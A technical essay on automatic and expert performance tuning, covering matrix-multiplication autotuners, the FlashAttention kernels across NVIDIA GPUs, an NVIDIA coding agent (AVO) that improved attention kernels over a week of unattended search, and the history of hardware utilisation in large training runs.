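Writing such kernels was slow. According to a slide on Netlib, a repository of numerical software, tuning software for a new processor often took more than a year, when hardware was doubling in speed every 18 months. A chip could therefore spend much of its useful life running badly tuned code.

PHiPAC, a project at Berkeley, replaced the expert's trial and error with a program that generated many versions of matrix multiplication in C, with different block sizes and loop orders, timed each one and kept the fastest. The code was very good, but Goto and van de Geijn (2002), in *On Reducing TLB Misses in Matrix Multiplication*, report that the search often took days or weeks. ATLAS, from the University of Tennessee, tried fewer versions and typically finished in hours.

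When a user installed ATLAS, it first ran small tests to estimate the size of the L1 cache and the number of registers. It then looked for the best cache tile, trying multiples of 4 from 16 to at most 80. Keeping that tile fixed, it searched for the best register tile, then for how many times to repeat the loop body in the code, then for each remaining setting. Tuning one setting at a time can miss good combinations, but trying every combination would have taken much longer. Yotov and colleagues recorded search times from under ten minutes on the Alpha to more than eight hours on Intel's Itanium 2. The Itanium 2 has 128 registers, which allow a great many register tiles. The ATLAS developers skipped the full search on it in one of their own comparisons because it took too long.

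Measuring performance is attractive because it is hard to predict by reasoning about the processor. In one experiment, Schardl replaced some of the loads in his kernel with instructions that rearrange numbers already in registers. The new kernel made half as many loads from the L1 cache and executed slightly fewer instructions, yet it took 0.063 seconds instead of 0.052. The rearranging instructions ran on one of the execution units that the arithmetic used, and those units had become the bottleneck. An automated search would have picked the faster kernel just by timing both.

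FFTW and SPIRAL compute Fourier transforms, which break a signal down into its frequencies. Yotov and colleagues point out that these systems use search to choose among algorithms, while ATLAS chooses parameter values for one algorithm. The fast Fourier algorithm splits a transform of n points into smaller transforms whose sizes multiply to n. For 1,024 points there are more than 500 ordered ways to do this, such as 32 × 32 or 4 × 16 × 16. All give the same answer, apart from rounding, but they access memory in different patterns.

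FFTW assembles a plan from small routines that its developers generated in advance, and times alternative plans on the user's machine, often in a few seconds. SPIRAL starts from mathematical formulas for the transform, rewrites them by known rules, turns the results into code and times the code. Both teams reported speeds competitive with the best hand-tuned libraries. In both systems, people supplied the mathematical rules that made every candidate correct, so the search only had to find a fast one.

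### Whether search beats a model

The success of ATLAS convinced many researchers that processors had become too complicated for formulas to find the best settings, and that only timing real code could. Yotov and colleagues tested this belief by keeping the ATLAS code generator and replacing its search with an analytical model, so any difference in speed could come only from the settings.

The model works out what has to fit where. With the loop order that ATLAS uses, a cache tile of size N needs room for all N² numbers of one matrix, one column of N numbers from another, and a single number of the result:

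N² + N + 1 ≤ cache size

The Alpha's L1 cache holds 8,192 numbers, so N can be at most 90. A refined calculation that accounts for the register tile and how the cache discards old data gives 84. ATLAS's search chose 72. The fastest size was 88, which ATLAS never tried because its developers had capped the search at 80.

The comparison covered ten processors. The table below gives the kernels' shares of peak speed on five of them, calculated from the measured speeds and the clock rates and FLOPs per cycle that Goto and van de Geijn list. The last column is for the full ATLAS distribution, which can substitute kernels that experts wrote by hand.

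| Processor | Model | Refined model | Search | Full ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha 21264 | 71% | – | 77% | 89% |
| IBM Power 3 | 82% | – | 84% | 84% |
| Itanium 2 | 30% | – | 67% | 82% |
| Opteron 240 | 46% | 73% | 74% | 93% |
| Pentium 4 | 23% | 36% | 38% | 83% |

Measuring the hardware took a couple of minutes, after which the model chose its settings in no measurable time. On the Alpha and the Power 3, its code ran nearly as fast as the code found by search. On Sun's UltraSPARC IIIi, its kernel was 17% faster, because ATLAS had measured the cache as a quarter of its true size and so never tried the larger tiles.

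One of the model's big failures was on the Itanium 2, where it sized tiles for the L1 cache even though that cache does not hold floating-point numbers. With a tile size of 360, chosen to fit the L3 cache, the kernel would run at roughly 77% of peak, which is faster than the search achieved with tile sizes limited to 80.

On the Opteron, the search selected a setting meant for chips that multiply and add in one instruction, which the Opteron could not do. The setting worked because it stopped ATLAS from arranging the instructions itself and left that to the C compiler and the processor, which did it better. Yotov and colleagues then added a rule based on this to the model, which matched the search on the Opteron and nearly matched it on the Pentium 4.

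Search therefore helped find what the model had missed, but a person could then turn the discovery into a formula that needed no search. *A Family of High-Performance Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (Gunnels, Henry and van de Geijn, 2001) had already argued for deriving block sizes mathematically instead of by brute force. Google's engineers do something similar when they turn CATWILD's tuning results into better defaults for XLA. But somebody still has to notice the mistakes in analytical models on each new chip.

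The last column matters more than the comparison between search and model. On the Pentium 4, expert kernels were more than twice as fast as anything the search produced. No search could have found those kernels, because the ATLAS generator could not produce the chip's vector instructions. On the UltraSPARC, the vendor's library was about 50% faster than the generated code, probably because it fetched data for the next tile in advance, which the generator also could not do. On the two IBM machines, where the generator had every feature it needed, the generated code matched or nearly matched the vendor's library. ATLAS's reputation for rivalling vendor libraries came partly from the hand-written kernels in its distribution.

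### Autotuning for deep learning

Deep learning revived this line of work because it created many operations that no library covered well. NVIDIA supplies hand-tuned libraries for its GPUs, chiefly cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for convolutions and other neural-network operations. Their programmers may not have tuned them for a new kind of layer, or for a familiar one with unusual dimensions.

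TVM, a compiler that researchers at the University of Washington presented in 2018, separates what an operation computes from how the chip carries it out. An expert writes a template for the second part, leaving choices such as tile sizes and loop orders for TVM to search. Since timing every candidate would take too long, TVM trains a model on the measurements so far and uses the model's predictions to decide what to time next. Its developers reported speedups of 1.2 to 3.8 times over existing frameworks that relied on hand-tuned libraries. On a server GPU, the gain was largest for a game-playing network with an unusual convolution that cuDNN handled poorly, and smaller for standard image networks.

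The templates still took experts a lot of work to write. Ansor, which followed in 2020, builds the structure of the program from general rules, fills in the details at random and improves the results with an evolutionary search. It could find programs that no TVM template allowed. Its developers reported speedups over the best alternative of up to 3.8 times on an Intel processor but only 1.7 times on an NVIDIA GPU. These are best cases, so they are weak evidence of the typical gain.

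Triton, a language and compiler that Philippe Tillet began at Harvard and continued at OpenAI, leaves more of the work to the programmer. The programmer writes the kernel in terms of whole tiles, and the compiler decides how to divide each tile among the GPU's threads and move it through the chip's memories. Triton's automatic search only times the tile sizes and related settings that the programmer lists. OpenAI said in 2021 that a 16-bit matrix multiplication written in under 25 lines of Triton could match cuBLAS. Most GPU programmers could not have matched cuBLAS by hand, but the Triton code was no faster than the library.

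Autotuners have since become ordinary parts of the training stack. PyTorch's compiler generates Triton code for fused operations on GPUs, and in its most thorough setting it times Triton matrix multiplications against the vendor's routine and keeps the faster one. The result can't be slower than the vendor's routine, apart from the time spent tuning. CATWILD does similar tuning on Google's TPUs.

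These systems have little left to gain on large, regular matrix multiplications. The standard routine on the H100 is probably already close to the chip's power limit, much as Goto's kernels were close to the peak performance of the processors of their day. The systems are more likely to find gains on new chips, unusual matrix shapes and fused operations, which experts have not yet optimized.

All these systems search a space that people designed, which limits what they can find. ATLAS could not exceed a tile size of 80, TVM could not search outside its templates, and Ansor combines rules that its developers chose. Within a well-designed space, automatic search repeatedly matched experts with a fraction of the labour. The larger gains came from adding something to the space, such as vector instructions or fetching data early, and for most of this history only people could do that. An agent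 that edits source code could in principle make such additions itself, because it isn't restricted to a fixed list of options.

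## Attention kernels: FlashAttention and NVIDIA's AVO agent

Attention is a hard test for an agent that edits source code, because experts have rewritten its kernel for each recent generation of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. The best known of these kernels is FlashAttention, an open-source project with four versions since 2022. *AVO* (Chen, Ye et al., 2026) reports that a coding agent at NVIDIA beat the fourth version by up to 10.5% after a week of unattended work. How much that gain helps training depends on how close the experts had already come to the hardware's limits and on which part of attention the agent improved.

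### Why plain attention is slow

To relate tokens to one another, attention uses a query, a key and a value for every token, each a list of d numbers, where d is usually 64 or 128. For N tokens, these lists form three matrices, Q, K and V, with N rows and d columns. Leaving out a constant that scales the scores, the calculation is:

S = QKᵀ

P = softmax(S)

O = PV

Each entry of S is a score for a pair of tokens, computed by comparing one token's query with the other's key. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights, and each row of O is the average of the value vectors under those weights. Language models add a causal mask, which hides later tokens, so a kernel can skip about half of the scores.

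S and P each have N² entries, while each input has only Nd. A plain implementation runs the three steps as separate kernels, writing S and P to the GPU's main memory and reading them back. The first multiplication does 2N²d FLOPs and writes 2N² bytes, at two bytes per score, so its arithmetic intensity can't exceed d FLOPs per byte. The A100 has a peak of 312 TFLOP/s and memory bandwidth of at most 2 terabytes per second, so its ridge point is at least 156 FLOPs per byte. Even the matrix multiplications in plain attention are therefore memory-bound, and softmax is much more so.

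In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) avoided this traffic by doing all three steps in one kernel that never writes S or P to main memory. They timed attention for GPT-2, an early language model, on 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens with 16 heads. At that size, a single copy of S takes 2.1 gigabytes. Plain attention moved 40.3 gigabytes to and from main memory during the forward and backward passes and took 41.7 milliseconds on an A100. FlashAttention moved 4.4 gigabytes and took 7.3 milliseconds, making it 5.7 times as fast even though it did 13% more arithmetic.

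### The running softmax

On-chip memory is too small to hold S, so the kernel works on tiles, each covering a block of queries and a block of keys. Softmax is awkward to compute this way because every proportion depends on the sum of its whole row, and a tile contains only part of the row. Implementations also subtract the row's largest score from every score to keep the exponentials from overflowing, and the largest score may be in a later tile.

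FlashAttention gets around this with an older technique called online softmax. For each row, the kernel keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials so far (ℓ) and the weighted sum of the values so far (o). When a new tile arrives with scores s and values v, the kernel updates all three:

m′ = max(m, largest s)

ℓ′ = 2^(m − m′) × ℓ + sum of 2^(s − m′)

o′ = 2^(m − m′) × o + sum of 2^(s − m′) × v

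After the last tile, the output for the row is o/ℓ. (Softmax normally uses powers of e, but a kernel can multiply the scores by a constant and use powers of 2, which are easier to compute.)

Suppose a row has the scores 1, 2, 4 and 3 for the values 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each tile covers two scores. In the first tile the largest score is 2, so the weights are 2^(1−2) = 0.5 and 2^(2−2) = 1. The sum of the weights is ℓ = 1.5, and the weighted sum of the values is o = 0.5 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 25. The second tile raises the maximum to 4, so the kernel multiplies both sums by 2^(2−4) = 0.25 before adding the new tile, whose weights are 1 and 0.5. This gives ℓ = 0.375 + 1.5 = 1.875 and o = 6.25 + 30 + 20 = 56.25, so the output is 56.25/1.875 = 30. The method is exact apart from rounding, and calculating the whole row at once gives the same output here, since the weights 2, 4, 16 and 8 add up to 30 and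 the weighted sum is 900.

The backward pass needs P again. FlashAttention keeps m and ℓ for each row instead of storing P, and recalculates the tiles of S and P on the chip, which accounts for the extra 13% of arithmetic. Recomputation usually saves memory but takes more time. Here it saves time too, because reading P from main memory would take longer than recalculating it.

Dao and colleagues also calculated that plain attention moves on the order of N² numbers, while FlashAttention moves on the order of N²d²/M, where M is how many numbers fit in on-chip memory. With d = 64 and room for 50,000 numbers, the second quantity is about a twelfth of the first. They proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of on-chip memory, so later versions had to find their gains elsewhere.

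FlashAttention's speedup for whole training runs depended on the baseline. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with two widely used implementations. But BERT-large, another language model, trained only 15% faster than the record in MLPerf, an industry benchmark for which companies tune their code heavily.

### Four versions on three GPUs

FlashAttention left much of the A100's arithmetic capacity unused, and more went unused on each new GPU. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023), *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) and *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) report the following results for 16-bit precision. The shares of peak are for the forward pass, except FlashAttention-2's H100 figure, which is overall.

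| Version | GPU | Share of peak | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | 30–50% | 2–4 over plain attention |
| 2 (July 2023) | A100 | up to 73% | about 2 over version 1 |
| 2, without new instructions | H100 | 35% | – |
| 3 (July 2024) | H100 | up to 75% | 1.5–2.0 over version 2 |
| 4 (March 2026) | B200 | up to 71% | up to 1.3 over NVIDIA's cuDNN library |

With the memory traffic gone, the bottleneck on the A100 was how the kernel split its work. The chip multiplies matrices on special units called tensor cores. It does other arithmetic at only 19.5 TFLOP/s, so a FLOP outside the tensor cores takes 16 times as long. Version 1 divided by ℓ after every tile, while version 2 divides only at the end, as in the example above. Version 1 also gave each of the chip's 108 processing units a whole head of one sequence, so a batch of a few long sequences left many units idle. Version 2 splits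 the sequence among them, an idea Dao credits to Philippe Tillet, who had used it in Triton.

Dao made a similar change inside each processing unit, where threads run in groups of 32 called warps. In version 1, each warp took a slice of the keys, and the warps then combined their partial results through shared memory, a small, fast memory on the unit. In version 2, each warp takes a slice of the queries, so the warps don't need to combine results in the forward pass. Dao still picked the tile sizes by hand, from about four options, and noted that an autotuner could do it. But an autotuner for the old kernel couldn't have found the other changes, because the kernel had no settings for them.

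The effect on training again followed Amdahl's law. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained 29% faster with version 2 than with version 1 on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, but only 4% faster on sequences of about 2,000, where attention takes a smaller share of training time.

FlashAttention-2 ran faster on the H100 than on the A100 but reached only about half as large a share of the chip's peak speed. The H100's tensor cores and data-loading unit can work in the background while other instructions run, but FlashAttention-2 didn't use this. Exponentials were also a growing problem, because the H100 can do 989 TFLOP/s of matrix multiplication but only 3.9 trillion exponentials per second. With heads of size 128, the exponentials take half as long as the matrix multiplications.

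Version 3 hides most of that time. Some warps only load data. Two other groups of warps take turns, one calculating softmax while the other keeps the tensor cores busy. Each group also starts the multiplication for its next tile before finishing the current one. In one test the full kernel reached 661 TFLOP/s. It dropped to 582 without the overlap inside each group and to 570 without the specialised warps. The best speed in any 16-bit test was 740 TFLOP/s. That is about what a perfect matrix multiplication could reach at the reduced clock speed Pedersen and colleagues measured on an H100, though a short benchmark may not slow the clock that much.

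The B200 doubled the rate at which each processing unit does matrix multiplications but left its exponential rate and its shared-memory bandwidth unchanged. Zadouri and colleagues counted the clock cycles that a tile of 256 queries and 128 keys would need, with heads of size 128:

matrix multiplications: 4 × 256 × 128 × 128 / 8,192 = 2,048 cycles

exponentials: 256 × 128 / 16 = 2,048 cycles

The exponentials now take as long as the matrix multiplications, so the kernel slows down whenever the two don't overlap. FlashAttention-4 calculates 10 to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. After rounding to 16 bits, the polynomial is almost as accurate as the special hardware that normally calculates exponentials.

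It also skips most of the rescaling in the running softmax. The formulas remain correct if m is somewhat out of date, so the kernel updates m only when a new maximum would change the scale by a factor of more than 256. In the example, the kernel would keep m = 2, so the second tile's weights would be 4 and 2, the totals would be ℓ = 7.5 and o = 225, and the output would still be 30.

Shared memory is the bottleneck in the backward pass, where a 128 by 128 tile needs 2,560 cycles of matrix multiplication but 3,328 cycles of shared-memory traffic. FlashAttention-4 uses a new feature of the B200 that lets two processing units work on one multiplication, with each loading only half of one input. This cuts the shared-memory time to 2,688 cycles, 5% above the multiplication time.

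Experts took a long time to close these gaps even when they knew about them. In July 2023 Dao predicted that the H100's new instructions would make the kernel 1.5 to 2 times as fast, and version 3 delivered that gain a year later. The team published its first B200 code about eight months before announcing the finished version, according to its blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*. The post also says that NVIDIA's engineers have since built many of the same techniques into cuDNN, and that the latest cuDNN is about as fast as version 4.

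Some of this work is already losing its value. *Attn-QAT* (2026) notes that the B300, the B200's successor, computes exponentials twice as fast. It also predicts that NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, will speed up matrix multiplication again, which would shift the balance between the two operations.

### A week of unattended search

AVO stands for "agentic variation operators". In evolutionary search, a variation operator is the step that makes new candidates from old ones. Earlier systems asked a language model for one new program at a time, while a fixed procedure chose which old programs to show it and scored the results. Chen and colleagues instead gave the whole step to a general-purpose coding agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

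The agent could read all its earlier versions and their scores, edit the code, compile it, test it and measure where the time went. It also had programming guides, the source code of FlashAttention-4 and documentation for the chip. A candidate that gave wrong results scored zero. The agent saved a new version only if it was correct and at least as fast as the best so far. When progress stalled or the agent kept repeating unproductive attempts, a supervising mechanism reviewed the history and suggested new directions.

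Over seven days, the agent tried more than 500 directions and saved 40 versions. Its kernel reached up to 1,668 TFLOP/s on the B200, about 74% of peak. Chen and colleagues tested it on the forward pass at four sequence lengths, from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. On causal attention, it was 0.4 to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0 to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. On non-causal attention, it was 1.8 to 2.4% faster than cuDNN on long sequences, but the difference on short ones was within measurement noise.

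The agent had used these same benchmarks to score its work, so the results may overstate its gains. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the finished kernel on 80 combinations of batch size, sequence length and masking, most of which the agent had not used. The kernel was faster than FlashAttention-4 in 74 of the 80 cases, with an average gain of 3.0%. Its average gain over cuDNN was 10.0%, larger than on the original benchmarks, mainly because cuDNN did poorly on big batches of very long sequences. The agent's advantage over the experts therefore holds beyond those benchmarks, but it is small and varies with the workload.

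### What the agent changed

The largest gains came in five versions (8, 13, 20, 30 and 33), and speed hardly changed between them. Chen and colleagues analysed the last three, comparing each with the version just before it.

| Change | Version | Gain, non-causal | Gain, causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling without a branch | 20 | 8.1% | 1.6% |
| Overlapping correction with multiplication | 30 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
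| Moving registers between warps | 33 | 2.1% | about 0 |

Version 19 checked after every tile whether any row in a warp needed rescaling, and skipped the rescaling if none did. Skipping saved some multiplications, but the check made the threads wait for one another. Version 20 always calculated a rescaling factor, using 1 where no rescaling was needed. Without the branch, all the threads followed the same path, which also let the agent replace a blocking memory instruction with one that only enforces the order of operations. The extra arithmetic took much less time than the waiting had. The gain was smaller on causal attention because the kernel still used the old method on tiles that the mask affects.

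The kernel processes two tiles of queries at a time, and its correction warps rescale and normalise the outputs. Before version 30, these warps sat idle until the matrix multiplications for both tiles were finished. In version 30, the agent let them start on one tile's output while the tensor cores were still working on the other's.

The warps on a processing unit share a fixed number of registers. Following FlashAttention-4, the agent had given 192 to each of the eight softmax warps, 80 to each of the four correction warps and 48 to each of the remaining four. Measurements showed that the correction warps were running out of registers and spilling data into slower memory, while the softmax warps had more than they needed. Version 33 changes the allocations to 184, 88 and 56, which reduces spilling while keeping the total at 2,048.

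An autotuner could have found the new register split if somebody had listed it as a setting, but the other two changes alter the structure of the program.

The 8.1% gain is measured against the agent's own earlier kernel, not the experts' code. Together, the three changes made the non-causal kernel about 12% faster, but the final version beat cuDNN by at most 2.4%. Version 19 must therefore have been at least 8% slower than cuDNN on non-causal attention, and most of the jump only closed that gap.

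### Other kernels and older search methods

After tuning one kernel, the agent adapted it to grouped-query attention in about 30 minutes, with no human guidance on what to change. Many recent models use this variant, in which several query heads share the same keys and values, to save memory. On causal attention, the converted kernel was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN and up to 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4. If this holds more widely, automation may save more on the many variants of a kernel than on the main one, since experts rarely have time to tune every variant.

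Chen and colleagues also ran the agent on other kernels, with very different results:

| Kernel | Baseline | Search time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle attention (protein models) | NVIDIA's cuEquivariance | 7 days | 1.05–1.06 |
| Grouped matrix multiplication, 4-bit | OpenAI's Triton version | 24 hours | 1.10 |
| Sparse attention | MiniMax's version | 24 hours | 1.49 |
| Mixture-of-experts layer, 8-bit | FlashInfer-Bench reference | 24 hours | 1.60 |
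| GatedDeltaNet | Flash Linear Attention library | 7 days | up to 4.1 |

GatedDeltaNet is a newer alternative to attention whose computation grows in proportion to sequence length rather than its square. The largest gain was on the shortest sequences, where the time on a B300 fell from 1.785 to 0.435 milliseconds, a factor of 4.1. The gain is probably so large because the baseline, the Flash Linear Attention library, is written in Triton, which gives the programmer less control over the chip. On ordinary attention, Zadouri and colleagues' hand-written kernel was up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version on the B200. Experts might therefore have achieved much of the GatedDeltaNet gain too if they had spent months on this kernel.

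To test whether the agent's freedom mattered, Chen and colleagues compared AVO with three older evolutionary systems. One was OpenEvolve, an open-source version of Google's AlphaEvolve, which has also sped up an attention kernel. The three tasks were to optimise attention kernels used for running models rather than training them, and each system had about 11 hours per task on one H100. AVO's kernels beat those of the strongest rival, K-Search, by 22 to 39%, or about 31% on average. On one task, though, AVO's kernel was faster than the human-written reference code on only 10.5% of the workloads.

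The comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the agent's freedom, because AVO also has a supervisor. In a separate test, removing the supervisor nearly doubled the running time of the best kernel found in 24 hours for one attention task, from 18.4 to 34.6 microseconds. Without the supervisor, the agent tended to fix one compilation error and cause another, or to alternate between fast but incorrect kernels and slow but correct ones.

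Removing the reference material made less difference, raising the running time to 18.8 microseconds on the same task and by 14% on a mixture-of-experts layer. Neither task was the one on which the agent competed with FlashAttention-4, so these results don't show how much it depended on FlashAttention-4's source code in that case. On that task, the agent had access to the experts' finished design from the start and copied its register split. The result shows that an agent can improve on the best human kernel, but not whether it could have produced one as good without seeing it.

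More computing power also helped. Chen and colleagues ran eight searches in parallel for 32 hours, exchanging the best kernels between them every four hours. The resulting kernels ran in 4 to 13% less time than the best from eight searches run without exchanges.

### The backward pass

AVO's main results cover only the forward pass, but training spends more time on the backward pass. Attention does two matrix multiplications going forward and five going backward, so the forward pass accounts for only 2/7 of the arithmetic. Suppose attention takes a fifth of a training step, which is high for a large model with short sequences. If its time splits in the same proportion as its arithmetic, the forward kernel takes about 6% of the step. Making that kernel 3 to 10.5% faster would shorten the step by 0.2 to 0.5%. That would save a few hundred thousand dollars on a $100 million run, but it is a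 small part of the efficiency lost in training stacks.

Agents can also write backward kernels, as ForgeTrain's did, but the most detailed evidence on how much room remains there comes from human experts. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, describe a kernel from Meta and Colfax Research that is 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 cases on the B200. (Jay Shah also worked on versions 3 and 4.) The gains varied by case:

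| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Non-causal | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| Causal | −1.5% | 8.0% |

For non-causal attention, their kernel drops the running maximum and subtracts the same constant from every score. The constant cancels when the kernel divides by ℓ, so the kernel never has to rescale. However, very large or very small scores could fall outside the number format's range. The causal version takes its constant from the first tile of each row, checks for this problem and recalculates with the usual method if it occurs. The non-causal version also approximates every exponential in 16-bit arithmetic, so part of its gain comes from lower precision, and anyone who trains with it would need to check that the model learns equally well.

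AVO's agent either did not find this approach or did not keep it. AVO gained only 2.3 to 3.9% over FlashAttention-4's published speeds on non-causal attention, compared with 13.0% with this approach, although the two teams tested under different conditions. AVO did better on the causal forward pass. The small gains at the end of the agent's week were therefore due to the limits of its search, not the hardware.

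The non-causal forward pass is now close to the hardware limit. Stashuk and colleagues found that the tensor cores were busy for about 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so a perfect kernel would be less than 4% faster at the same clock speed. An earlier version of their backward kernel kept the tensor cores busy only 75% of the time, which left room for a speedup of about a third. They have since achieved part of that speedup, but the backward pass can probably still be sped up more than the forward pass, which AVO's agent worked on for a week.

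## Whole training runs tuned by hand, from GPT-3 to 2026

Besides speeding up attention kernels, engineers tuning a large training run decide how to split the model across thousands of chips, when the chips communicate, and how the run recovers when one fails. Published MFU figures give a rough record of their progress. MFU rose from about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 55% for a ByteDance run described in *MegaScale* (2024), but most figures published since then have been below 55%.

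### The record

The table below gives MFU as a share of the chip's peak at the run's precision. For 8-bit runs, the figure in brackets uses the 16-bit peak instead. "MoE" marks mixture-of-experts models.

| Year | Model (parameters) | Chips | Precision | MFU | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (175B) | V100 | 16-bit | 21% | Google, later estimate |
| 2021 | Megatron-LM test (1,000B) | 3,072 A100 | 16-bit | 39% | NVIDIA, adjusted |
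| 2022 | PaLM (540B) | 6,144 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 46% | Google |
| 2023 | LLaMA (65B) | 2,048 A100 | 16-bit | 49% | calculated from Meta's speed |
| 2024 | MegaScale (175B) | 12,288 A100 | 16-bit | 55% | ByteDance |
| 2024 | Llama 3 (405B) | 16,384 H100 | 16-bit | 41% | Meta |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (671B MoE) | 2,048 H800 | mostly 8-bit | 17% (35%) | calculated from DeepSeek's GPU-hours |
| 2025 | MegaScale-MoE (352B MoE) | 1,440 H800 | 16-bit | 28% | ByteDance |
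| 2025 | Llama 3 benchmark (405B) | 2,304 H100 | 16-bit | 54% | NVIDIA |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 benchmark (405B) | GB200 | 8-bit | 39% (78%) | NVIDIA |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 benchmark (MoE) | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 19% (37%) | NVIDIA |
| 2026 | Beam (501B MoE) | 6,144 GB300 | 16-bit | 21% | Reflection |

Some of these figures needed adjustment. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reported 52% of peak, but that counts recomputed work. The paper's formula for training time, which Hagemann and colleagues quote, uses 8 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 6, so the MFU was about 39%. The GPT-3 estimate comes from Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, and the figure for PaLM itself comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026). DeepSeek's technical report gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens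 for a model with 37 billion active parameters. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, each chip averaged 343 TFLOP/s, not counting attention.

The table also mixes real runs with short benchmarks. The tests in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) ran on NVIDIA's own cluster. NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 test, in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), forced the model to send equal numbers of tokens to every expert, which a real model doesn't do. Such benchmarks show what the software can do under good conditions. The table has no TPU run after PaLM because Google has published little about the MFU of its recent runs.

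### What the main techniques save

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta combined tensor, pipeline and data parallelism on 16,384 GPUs. The GPUs form 128 groups of 128, and each group holds one copy of the model. Within a group, tensor parallelism splits the matrices across the eight GPUs of a server, and pipeline parallelism spreads the layers over 16 servers. Tensor parallelism communicates most often, so it uses the fast links inside the server. Data parallelism connects the 128 copies over the slower network, because gradients and weights can be sent while the GPUs compute.

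Plain data parallelism wastes memory because every copy of the model stores the same optimiser state. For Adam, the usual optimiser, this state takes 12 bytes per parameter, which hold a 32-bit copy of the parameter and two running averages based on its gradients. Each Llama 3 GPU holds 405/128 = 3.2 billion parameters, so the optimiser state would fill 38 of its 80 gigabytes. Sharding divides the state among the 128 copies of the model, which leaves 0.3 gigabytes on each GPU.

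Sharding adds little traffic because, as Amer and colleagues explain, the usual way of adding up gradients already has two steps. Each GPU receives the total for one slice, and then the GPUs share their slices. With sharding, each GPU updates its own slice of the parameters between these two steps. Sharding and a pipeline that frees memory sooner together allowed Meta to train on sequences of 8,192 tokens without recomputation.

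Where memory is still short, engineers store only some intermediate results and recompute the rest when needed. ByteDance's *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports that this cut the memory for intermediate results by 46% and 57% in two mixture-of-experts models and changed training speed by less than 0.5%.

Interleaving reduces the idle time in pipeline parallelism by giving each GPU several short runs of layers instead of one long one, so work reaches the last GPU sooner. With P GPUs in the pipeline, V runs of layers on each and M portions of the batch:

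idle time / working time = (P − 1) / (V × M)

Narayanan and colleagues found that interleaving raised throughput by more than 10%. Llama 3 used 16 pipeline stages (P), and its number of layers implies that each stage was split into 8 chunks (V). On 8,192 GPUs, each copy of the model processed 32 sequences per step. If each sequence is one portion, the ratio of idle time to computing time was 15/256, or 5.9%. Meta then doubled the number of GPUs but kept the total batch the same, which left each copy 16 sequences and raised the ratio to 11.7%. That alone would lower the MFU from 43% to 43 × 1.059/1.117 = 40.8%, close to the 41% Meta reported.

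Newer schedules fill some of these gaps. In the backward pass, the previous stage of the pipeline needs only the input gradients, so the "zero bubble" schedule that Amer and colleagues describe postpones the weight gradients and computes them when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

Expert parallelism, which applies only to mixture-of-experts models, puts whole experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts. This keeps the matrices large, whereas tensor parallelism cuts every expert into thin slices that GPUs multiply inefficiently. ByteDance tested six models on one server and got 15 to 33% higher MFU by combining expert parallelism with splitting attention by sequence than by using tensor parallelism throughout the model.

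All of these layouts involve communication, and engineers run as much of it as they can at the same time as arithmetic. On 256 GPUs, this overlap raised MegaScale's MFU by 6.2 percentage points. MegaScale-MoE also cuts the data into tiles, so that a multiplication can start as soon as its first tile arrives. This shortened training steps by 7 to 13%.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a normalisation kernel that occupied so many of the GPU's processing units that communication kernels had to wait instead of overlapping with it. Replacing it with the version in NVIDIA's cuDNN library cut the step time by 10%. Normalisation usually takes a small share of the step time, so an automated search that ranked kernels by their own running time could easily have missed this kernel.

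Together, such changes can speed up training considerably, even compared with a well-known framework. MegaScale-MoE trained the 352-billion-parameter model 1.65 to 1.88 times as fast as Megatron-LM, with each system using its best layout. The Megatron-LM version was some months old, and its support for mixture-of-experts models was probably less mature than its support for dense ones.

Much of this work is still trial and error. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) timed the feasible layout combinations and kept the fastest. ByteDance's engineers manually set the order of operations and the number of processing units used for communication, and left automating this to future work. Agents have since begun to take over some of this tuning.

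### Why MFU has not kept rising

Chips' arithmetic has improved faster than the memory and links that supply it with data. The table below compares them at 16-bit precision. NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection between nearby GPUs, and the H800 is a version of the H100 with links slowed to comply with export rules.

| Chip | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory (TB/s) | FLOPs per byte of memory traffic | NVLink, one way (GB/s) | FLOPs per byte of NVLink traffic |
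|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 | 300 | 1,040 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.4 | 291 | 200 | 4,945 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 450 | 2,198 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 8.0 | 312 | 900 | 2,778 |

The ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed worsened most with the H100, whose arithmetic is 3.2 times as fast as the A100's but whose memory is only 1.7 times as fast. The GB200 barely worsens the ratio at 16 bits. (Its figures come from *LatentMoE* (2026) and from the specification that Hu cites.) Its arithmetic is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but many smaller operations still read and write 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. MegaScale-MoE's engineers saw the effect when they trained one model on three kinds of chip, with MFU falling as the chip's peak speed rose.

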